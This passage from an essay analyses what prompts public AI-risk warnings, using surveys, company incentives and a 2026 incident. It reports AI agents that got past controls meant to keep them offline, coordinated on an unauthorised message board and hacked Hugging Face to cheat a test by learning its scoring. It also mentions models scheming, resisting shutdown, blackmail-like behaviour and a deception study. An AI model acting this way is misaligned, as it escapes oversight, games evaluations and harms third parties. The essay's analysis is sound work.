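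The signatories interviewed signed because they wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably, would have been content if the pause failed but the public noticed the risks. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone believed what the letter said. Most of those interviewed worried more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs or concentrated power than about extinction, so coders who used the letter's text to record which harm each signatory feared would get many of them wrong.

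The signatories signed because they feared the effects of competition over a technology they did not understand. Many were alarmed that nobody could explain how the new models worked. Stuart Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4 at Microsoft, whether it had developed goals of its own, and Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." The interviewees were just as troubled by how fast companies were releasing products. Microsoft's chief executive had announced in February that "a race starts today", and Google had declared an internal emergency. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, blamed competition more than any developer's bad intentions.

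Some of the worries were much older than GPT-4. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards), cited Wiener's point that a machine may achieve exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted.

The Future of Life Institute chose the letter's date, so the signatories decided only whether to join. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute had approached hundreds of researchers personally and collected their signatures weeks before it published the letter. Some of them must have decided around the time of GPT-4's release or before, so the model was a less direct trigger than the eight days between its release and the letter's date make it appear. Because everyone interviewed had signed, the interviews cannot show why other researchers saw the same models and stayed silent.

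### Deciding to speak

According to International Business Times, Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned in September 2026 that AI executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he was right, their longest delay was between becoming worried and saying so publicly. Confidentiality agreements and company shares explain some of the silence. People may also be waiting for someone else to speak first.

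The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how such waiting can produce sudden changes. In a group of 100 worried researchers, one might speak unprompted, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. The first warning then leads to 99 more. But if the second researcher waits for two others instead of one, only the first speaks, even though the group's opinions are almost the same as before. The number of warnings is therefore a poor guide to how many people are worried, or how much.

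Something similar seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, had long put the chance of disaster at about even once AI reached human level, but he now thought it might come sooner. The same week, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, the figure Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just made famous, did not seem unreasonable. He added that nobody knew how to estimate the chance.

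By early October, Mowshowitz was calling the wave a "preference cascade" in *AI #189*, meaning that people voice opinions they had kept private after seeing others do so. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of survival to a coin toss. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. A dataset that treated these statements as independent would greatly exaggerate how many people had reacted directly to a technical event.

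### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of this concern stems from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

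| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 July | The attack | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses it | 8 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their findings | 36 |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay cites the attack and METR's report | 17 |

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the dates of the attack. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the incident with METR. The attack in the first row ended on 13 July, 61 days before the essay came out. For most of that time, outsiders knew only part of what had happened. OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in on 21 July and said eight days later that it was working with the outside investigators.

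Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts of the attack had suggested one or two agents. The investigators' report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding out how OpenAI scored it.

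In his essay, Amodei compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, and linked to METR's report. That part of his argument would have been hard to make in July, so the report's date is a better starting point than the attack's for measuring how quickly he responded. He may have heard some of the findings early, however. Altman, who had inside knowledge, was already talking about pacing development in July.

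Because nobody planned the attack, it is unusually good evidence that technical events can prompt warnings. It also changed some minds in private. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), an account of a conference in Berkeley that autumn, reports that the head of one AI laboratory said the attack had substantially increased his fear of losing control. But companies still influenced when the public learned of the attack. OpenAI chose the day of disclosure and invited the investigators in. If a company had kept a similar incident secret, there would be no date to study.

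### What researchers believe

Since 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of people who publish in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the last two covered five conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Forecast date for machines better at every task | Median chance of extinction or similar |
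|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked directly |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The forecast date is the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, provided that science continues without major disruption. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculate it from three pairs of years and probabilities given by each respondent. They fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, and the forecast date is the year when the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' earlier report on the 2022 results, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gave a forecast date of 2059.

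For the last column, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question they first used in 2022. Since 2016 they had also asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of such machines, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace's team did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, during the new wave of warnings. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Newspapers reported the findings alongside Coxon's resignation, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier and could not have been reacting to events in 2026.

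Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date moved by only a year or two. By October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the two public statements of that spring, it had come forward another 13 years. The respondents could have been reacting to both the models and the statements. The statements were about danger, yet the median estimate of the chance of extinction did not change, which suggests that the models influenced respondents more than the statements did. This matches the accounts of Hinton and Bengio, who also changed their minds mostly about timing.

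The median estimate of the chance of extinction then doubled from 5% to 10% between October 2023 and December 2024, but prominent open letters became rarer the following year. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next when a fairly small group raises its estimates. The mean rose only from 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%.

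Support for AI safety research grew earlier still. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and had reached only 72% by the end of 2024. Private concern therefore rose earlier and more gradually than public warnings did. Researchers' estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe did not change as much as the volume of warnings, which rose sharply in 2023 and fell in 2025.

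Respondents were also divided over a slowdown. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. Researchers can also put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

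The evidence for 2026 is much thinner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly. That is slightly above the 34% of 2024, but the poll can't show whether opinion had changed, because the questions differed and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

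Company researchers may have become worried earlier than these surveys suggest. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, a year before Jakub Pachocki and Amodei published their essays about it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company researchers were. AI Impacts hears mostly from academics because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

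### Who answers, and who pays

Critics doubt that the people who complete these surveys represent the field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, says he declined to take part in 2023 because many of the questions took the point of view of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Some also told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as a possible threat to human survival.

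Grace replied in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people did not know that the survey included questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have dropped out in annoyance. The most useful check is on respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than people, since they are unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm. Their median was also 5%.

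Grace wrote that money for such work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any particular donor. Much of it went on paying respondents about $50 each, to attract people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation. This is a good answer to the charge that donors bought a result, but a weaker one to Dietterich's objection to the choice of questions. Wording affects the answers a great deal. In 2023, respondents asked when machines could take over every occupation gave an average forecast of 2116, while those asked about every task gave 2047, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

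In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion from January 2024, Christiano considered how biased the survey would be if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Under this assumption, researchers with that view would make up only about 18% of the people invited, so the survey could be quite wrong about how worried the field is.

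A constant bias would matter less for changes over time, because it would affect every survey equally. But the response rate fell by half between 2016 and 2024, and nobody knows whether worried people became more or less likely to reply. A change in who answered probably can't explain the 13-year change in the forecast date, which is too large, but it could partly explain the rise in the estimated chance of extinction.

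### Advances without warnings, and warnings without advances

Technical progress alone is not enough to prompt warnings. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the method soon spread across the industry. It was among the most important advances of the decade, but no open letter on the scale of those of 2023 followed for a year. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that for most of the two years before the attack on Hugging Face, people who expected a catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, even though models had shown signs of scheming.

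Incidents did not reliably lead to warnings either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against what their developers or users intended. None had an effect like that of the July attack, which harmed another company and involved hundreds of agents working together.

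A defender of the technology hypothesis can answer that only some advances are alarming. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold was a great success at predicting the shapes of proteins, but few people had reason to fear losing control of it. This answer is reasonable, but the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if people decide which advances were alarming only after seeing which ones led to warnings.

Turing, Vinge and Yudkowsky, among others, issued warnings that were not prompted by a new result. Amodei's concern also predates the reasons he gave for the 2026 essay. Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who was not working in technology at the time, debated with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the danger. That was a year after AlexNet, but long before any AI system could act on its own as the agents did in 2026.

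In 2017 Amodei, then working on safety at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. The second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan closely resemble that suggestion. The attack on Hugging Face may explain the plan's timing, but the idea of coordination was at least nine years old.

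## How commercial interests can prompt, shape or suppress warnings

The attack on Hugging Face may explain the timing of Amodei's September essay, but so may Anthropic's commercial interests. Critics describe four ways a company can gain by warning about its own technology. Each depends on a different audience, so each would lead the company to warn at a different time.

| What the company gains | Who has to hear the warning | When warnings should come |
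|---|---|---|
| Proof that its product is powerful | Investors and customers | Just before funding rounds and launches |
| Rules that burden its rivals | Lawmakers | While lawmakers are writing rules |
| Less attention to present harms | Lawmakers and journalists | When lawsuits or rules about those harms threaten |
| A reputation for safety | Customers and recruits | Steadily, with more after damage to the reputation |

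### Danger as proof of power

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts but presents them as dangers. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta's "mind-control ray", the exaggerated claim that its advertising can make people buy almost anything. Critics who repeat this claim as an accusation help Mark Zuckerberg promote it to investors.

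Vinsel complained about critics, but AI companies also make alarming claims about their own products. Andrew Ng writes in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs, whom he does not name, have used the supposed dangers to interest investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".

The blog Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings beside its launches and fundraising, and concludes that the warnings and fundraising keep falling in the same week. The blogger admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. Of the five warnings listed for 2026, three came within a week of a launch or a fundraising step. Two of those were part of the event, the April announcement of the Mythos model and the October prospectus. The third, *When AI builds itself*, was the only separate warning to come that close to an event. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark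 helped to write the report, which came out on 4 June, three days after the company filed confidentially for its listing. The other two warnings, Amodei's pacing essays, came ten and eleven days from the nearest such events.

Anthropic's prospectus is mild, which is one reason to doubt that the company uses warnings of danger to impress investors. Another is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long, hopeful essay about AI curing diseases and reducing poverty. He published it in October 2024, six weeks before Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic. One essay is weak evidence, but someone who thought fear was the best way to raise money would probably not have published it.

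*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that talk of extinction increased investment and finds none. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted money to generative AI and made people more worried about it. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper isn't neutral. Its explanation is still plausible, since the boom in generative AI began before either of that year's famous statements.

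### Rules that burden rivals

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular of these suspicions. Complying with a safety rule can cost about the same however much a company earns. Suppose testing models and hosting inspectors costs $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, because the rule burdens smaller competitors more. The technology investor David Sacks makes this argument about Anthropic, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden open-source competitors.

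Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, makes a similar case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), although he accepts that Amodei is sincere. He objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, including a requirement for rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside companies. He argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas AI evaluators would depend on the company's goodwill. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff around them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the plan to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose the company's fraud.

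Sacks objects to the rules themselves, while Karpf wants stricter rules that the industry has not written. Some of Anthropic's record supports Karpf. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024 and endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53, the next year. But after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

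On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft federal bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model imminently threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Such a high threshold would have protected Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic, so the bill is poor evidence that the company planned to burden them. It looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules. That motive is also self-interested, but it gives a company less reason to frighten people.

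The September essay's timing is weak evidence for the prediction that warnings cluster while lawmakers are writing rules. The essay came 34 days before Politico's report, but Congress had been arguing since 2025 about whether to override state AI laws, so almost any date in 2026 would have fitted the prediction.

### Distraction from present harms

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have found a new way to avoid regulation, which is to direct attention to much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making.

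Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing of the European Union's AI Act. In early 2023 legislators were negotiating rules on documented problems such as discrimination. The pause letter followed in March and the extinction statement in May. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the Act. He thinks the companies' chiefs probably noticed how well the message worked and kept using it, rather than planning this at a secret meeting.

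The dates do not fit his argument as well as he suggests. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, though their companies had much to lose from the Act. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it kept rules against discriminatory systems and added duties, absent from the Commission's 2021 proposal, for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies therefore seem to have more rules to follow because of fears of catastrophe. The Commission's main proposal to postpone and simplify parts of the Act came in November 2025, when politicians were talking less about extinction than in 2023.

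Swoboda and colleagues add that executives were only some of the signatories of the extinction statement, and that academics and campaigners do not share the executives' financial interests. Survey experiments have also found little sign that stories about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. Legislators could still be distracted, because they have limited time and may respond differently from the public.

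In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that a speculative bubble has inflated fears of superintelligence, and that these fears divert attention from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. If he is right, the fears should shrink when the bubble bursts. He also relied on the claim that no AI system had shown strategic awareness or contributed much to designing its successors. Events in 2026 made that claim outdated, although companies could still use a real danger to distract people from other harms.

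In November 2025 Amodei defended warnings by saying that AI companies would repeat the cigarette makers' mistake if they knew of dangers and kept quiet, according to Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului*. A company that has publicly described a danger also finds it harder to claim in court that it did not know about it.

### Safety as a brand

Anthropic's reputation for caution has been good for business. Kahn reports that the steps it took to prevent catastrophes also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which most companies want. By November 2025, businesses provided 80% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. Newcomer argues that support for regulation helps Anthropic recruit and keep researchers, and that the message is good marketing because it is sincere. If so, evidence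 that warnings are profitable doesn't show that they are dishonest.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, rejects this defence in *Dear AI Companies*. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that do not believe them are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling".

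Newport leaves out a third position, which Anthropic has held since its founding. Its leaders believe that others will build powerful AI anyway, so they prefer to have cautious companies at the front of the field. The Ford comparison omits this problem, because a driver can avoid Ford's trucks by buying another make, but nobody could avoid a rival's uncontrolled AI by choosing Claude. However, any competitor could use Anthropic's argument to excuse almost anything short of recklessness. Karpf's objection is harder to answer. He grants that Amodei is worried, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

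Branding explains why Anthropic warns more than its rivals, but not why Amodei published his essay in September. A company may speak up when something damages its reputation. The essay appeared four days after Coxon publicly criticised Anthropic. In October Amodei published a long defence of the company's record after Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, attacked Anthropic's response to criticism of the leaked bill. Both cases fit this version of the branding argument better than they fit a plan to impress investors before funding rounds. They also fit sincere concern, since a worried person will often answer an accusation of hypocrisy.

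### Worried outsiders, old beliefs and quiet companies

In October 2026 Alexander called the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false" because experts without ties to large AI companies were just as worried as those inside. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. Most respondents to the surveys by Katja Grace's team are academics, and many of them thought a catastrophe was a serious possibility. But the surveys measure how many researchers are worried, while the money hypothesis is partly about when company chiefs speak. Outsiders may also have heard of the danger through company publicity, so their opinions are not entirely independent.

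People who left the companies are more useful witnesses, because some risked or gave up money to speak. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares and that Coxon probably gave up millions in Anthropic shares. This is strong evidence that they were sincere, but we can learn little from it about the motives of those who stayed.

Alexander also argues that the company chiefs held these views before they had companies, and cites Amodei's part in the 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky. This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic's commercial needs created Amodei's beliefs, but those needs could still affect when he voices them.

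Other defenders of the companies point out that companies that rarely warn also raise money. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, according to Newcomer, though investors were also judging its rocket launch and internet businesses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who dismisses fears of extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. These cases show that a company does not need to warn to raise money, but warnings might still help some companies as marketing, because a reputation for caution is worth more if competitors don't share it.

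### GPT-2 and Mythos

Amodei has twice helped to announce a model that its makers considered too dangerous to release straight away. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and said people might use the full version to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. According to *Mythical monster* (2026), Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth the size immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already built a copy in August, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

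On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The company offered the model only to selected organisations that would use it to repair software, and provided up to $100 million in free usage. It released Mythos 5 to the public on 9 June with stronger safeguards.

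| | GPT-2 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 February 2019 | 7 April 2026 |
| Stated danger | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Attacks on software |
| First outside users | Anyone, for a much smaller version | More than 50 organisations |
| Full or general release | 5 November 2019 | 9 June 2026 |
| Delay after announcement | 264 days | 63 days |
| Likely commercial cost | Almost none | Sales and part of a technical lead |
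| Next large investment | $1 billion from Microsoft, 158 days later | $65 billion round, 51 days later |

The evidence for the danger was much better in 2026 than in 2019, when OpenAI could only guess what people would do with machine-generated text. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz considered GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the caution reasonable at the time. He accepted Anthropic's word about Mythos because the company had identified numerous bugs and leading technology and security companies were cooperating with it. He reasoned that false claims would quickly have backfired. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Simon Willison also found the risks credible.

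Delaying GPT-2's release cost OpenAI hardly any revenue, because the company had no commercial product. The delay also made OpenAI famous shortly before it needed capital. OpenAI created a for-profit arm 25 days after the announcement, and Microsoft invested in July. This sequence is what we would expect if the delay served as advertising, although Microsoft also gained a large customer for its cloud computing service.

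The Mythos delay was longer than the 63 days in the table, because Anthropic first had models of this class in February. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei put the delay at four months and said it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It was one of nine costly safety decisions Amodei listed in his October reply to Calvin. Calvin had listed nine charges against Anthropic, including huge computing deals and quietly changed safety commitments, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Calvin suspected that Anthropic's staff would have seen the same nine actions as proof of greed if OpenAI had taken them.

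Anthropic also gained from withholding Mythos. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* describes closed-door briefings for international financial regulators and predicts that the model will help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration. The restricted programme also introduced the model to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large companies. On 28 May, before the public could use Mythos, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times the February figure. Investors may have been paying for the publicity, for growing sales or for the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. If they were paying for the abilities, the valuation would have risen as the advertising hypothesis predicts even if Anthropic had never issued a warning.

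### The price of speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that they had promised not to. Those who refused risked losing the chance to sell their shares, even if they kept the shares. Former employees' silence is therefore very hard to interpret, because someone who was worried but had signed would look the same in a dataset as someone who was not worried.

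After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI released most former employees from them. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements but had never tied them to earned shares. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

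Shares can discourage criticism without any such promise. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the first valuation would have had about $5 million at the second. A warning that lowered the shares' value by a given percentage would therefore have cost that employee about five times as much. If this effect is strong, employees should warn less during investment booms. More than 1,300 people at AI companies signed the petition in July 2026, which suggests that the effect is not overwhelming, at least when a warning does not single out the signatory's employer.

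A stock market listing may later make employees freer to speak. Employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait up to about six months before selling their shares. If money has been keeping people at Anthropic quiet, more of them are likely to leave and speak out once they have sold.

### Warnings and the sale of shares

When Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it did not give the number or price of the shares and said the notice was not an offer to sell them. It published the notice under Rule 135 of US securities law, which lets a company disclose only limited facts about a planned offering.

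Despite these restrictions, Amodei published essays in June and September and defended Anthropic's record on 21 October, five days before the public filing. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what its lawyers advised, but the restrictions may even have favoured warnings, because an essay calling for slower progress is less likely to look like a sales pitch than a prediction of enormous profits. A company preparing to list might therefore talk less about its prospects and relatively more about danger, even if its opinions have not changed.

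Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in prospectuses. Anthropic's list was still unusual. In the draft, it was nearly twice as long as the 48-page description of the business, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of its 277 pages, or 14%, to risks, less than half the proportion in Anthropic's. Few companies, if any, had told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

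Anthropic's more specific warnings were that models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail, and that safety test results are less reliable when models can recognise the test. Investors needed this information because a serious accident could lead to lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers.

Employees' warnings may also have limited what Anthropic could leave out of its prospectus. After Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction, The State of AI argued that a prospectus playing down the danger would contradict the company's own head of alignment science. The draft that investors saw later that month mentioned "existential risks", but the phrase may already have been in the first draft, from June, which remained confidential.

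Anthropic also used the danger of AI to promote itself. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the founders' letter presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks. Reuters found that Anthropic was less confident elsewhere in the draft, where it said the returns on its safety spending were uncertain.

More such warnings will follow on a commercial timetable, because listed companies have to describe their main risks in every annual report. OpenAI has also filed draft papers, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, so its public prospectus should appear shortly before it lists.

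### Nonprofits, authors and sceptics

Charities that work on AI risk have incentives too. They need donations, and public fear of AI helps them raise money. Some of their future funding may come from the industry. Kahn reports that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity. If much of this goes to AI safety groups, their budgets will depend on Anthropic's share price even though they are supposed to criticise the company. So far, this has not stopped the Center for AI Safety from attacking Anthropic just before its listing.

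Publishers also help set the timing of warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, then gave interviews on an ordinary book tour. They had held their opinions for many years, so their publisher's schedule explains the timing better than any new model does.

Another incentive Ng mentions is that strict laws create business for companies that help others comply. He alludes to an unnamed prominent backer of SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics pointed out the conflict.

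In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list ways companies gain from talk of extinction, including publicity, recruitment and favourable rules. They add that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests unintentionally. Scholars can also have reasons to stay quiet. The subject was so sensitive that the three withheld at least seven references and thanked none of their advisers by name.

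Sceptics also have interests. Strict rules on AI research would hurt LeCun's company, and Ng, who invests in AI startups, says he strongly favours open-source software. Newport writes for a large audience that likes criticism of technology companies. If a financial interest is a reason to distrust a warning, it is equally a reason to distrust reassurance. Ng says he usually argues about a policy's effects rather than its supporters' motives, because he finds motives hard to guess.

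### Fear as a reason to invest

Fear of AI has also raised money directly. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, which had been warning about superhuman machines for most of the previous decade. In early 2015 Altman wrote that such machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, which they founded partly because they did not want Google to control the technology.

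Anthropic's founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, said they wanted to build a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that they believed safety research required advanced models. In 2023, for example, Hubinger was training a version of Claude to deceive its users so that his team could test whether standard methods would remove the deception. A weak model might lie too clumsily for the test to be useful. By this argument, a safety company needs more capital the more dangerous AI seems, so a sincere warning is also a reason to invest.

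Anthropic's first investors had similar worries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who also gave money to reduce AI risk and was later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in April 2022. This is the clearest case of warnings preceding investment, but critics describe investors who are persuaded by alarming announcements that AI will be powerful. These investors already believed it would be, and they wanted to make it safer as well as earn a return. The two rounds together came to about 1% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026, so safety-minded donors and investors cannot account for the later boom.

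Commercial needs soon competed with the original fear. Page Hedley recalled that when he proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to OpenAI's executives in 2017, Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win, according to a *New Yorker* report that Alexander quotes. Investment also came long after the early warnings. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* 20 years before Anthropic's first funding round, so a study that looks for investment in the months after each warning would miss its influence on that investment.

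## How news media select and amplify warnings

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* online in 2001, and hardly any journalists wrote about it. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic 25 years later, his posts on X became international news within days. Any list of remembered warnings reflects what journalists chose to cover, so we need to know how journalists choose stories to tell the hypotheses apart.

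### From statement to headline

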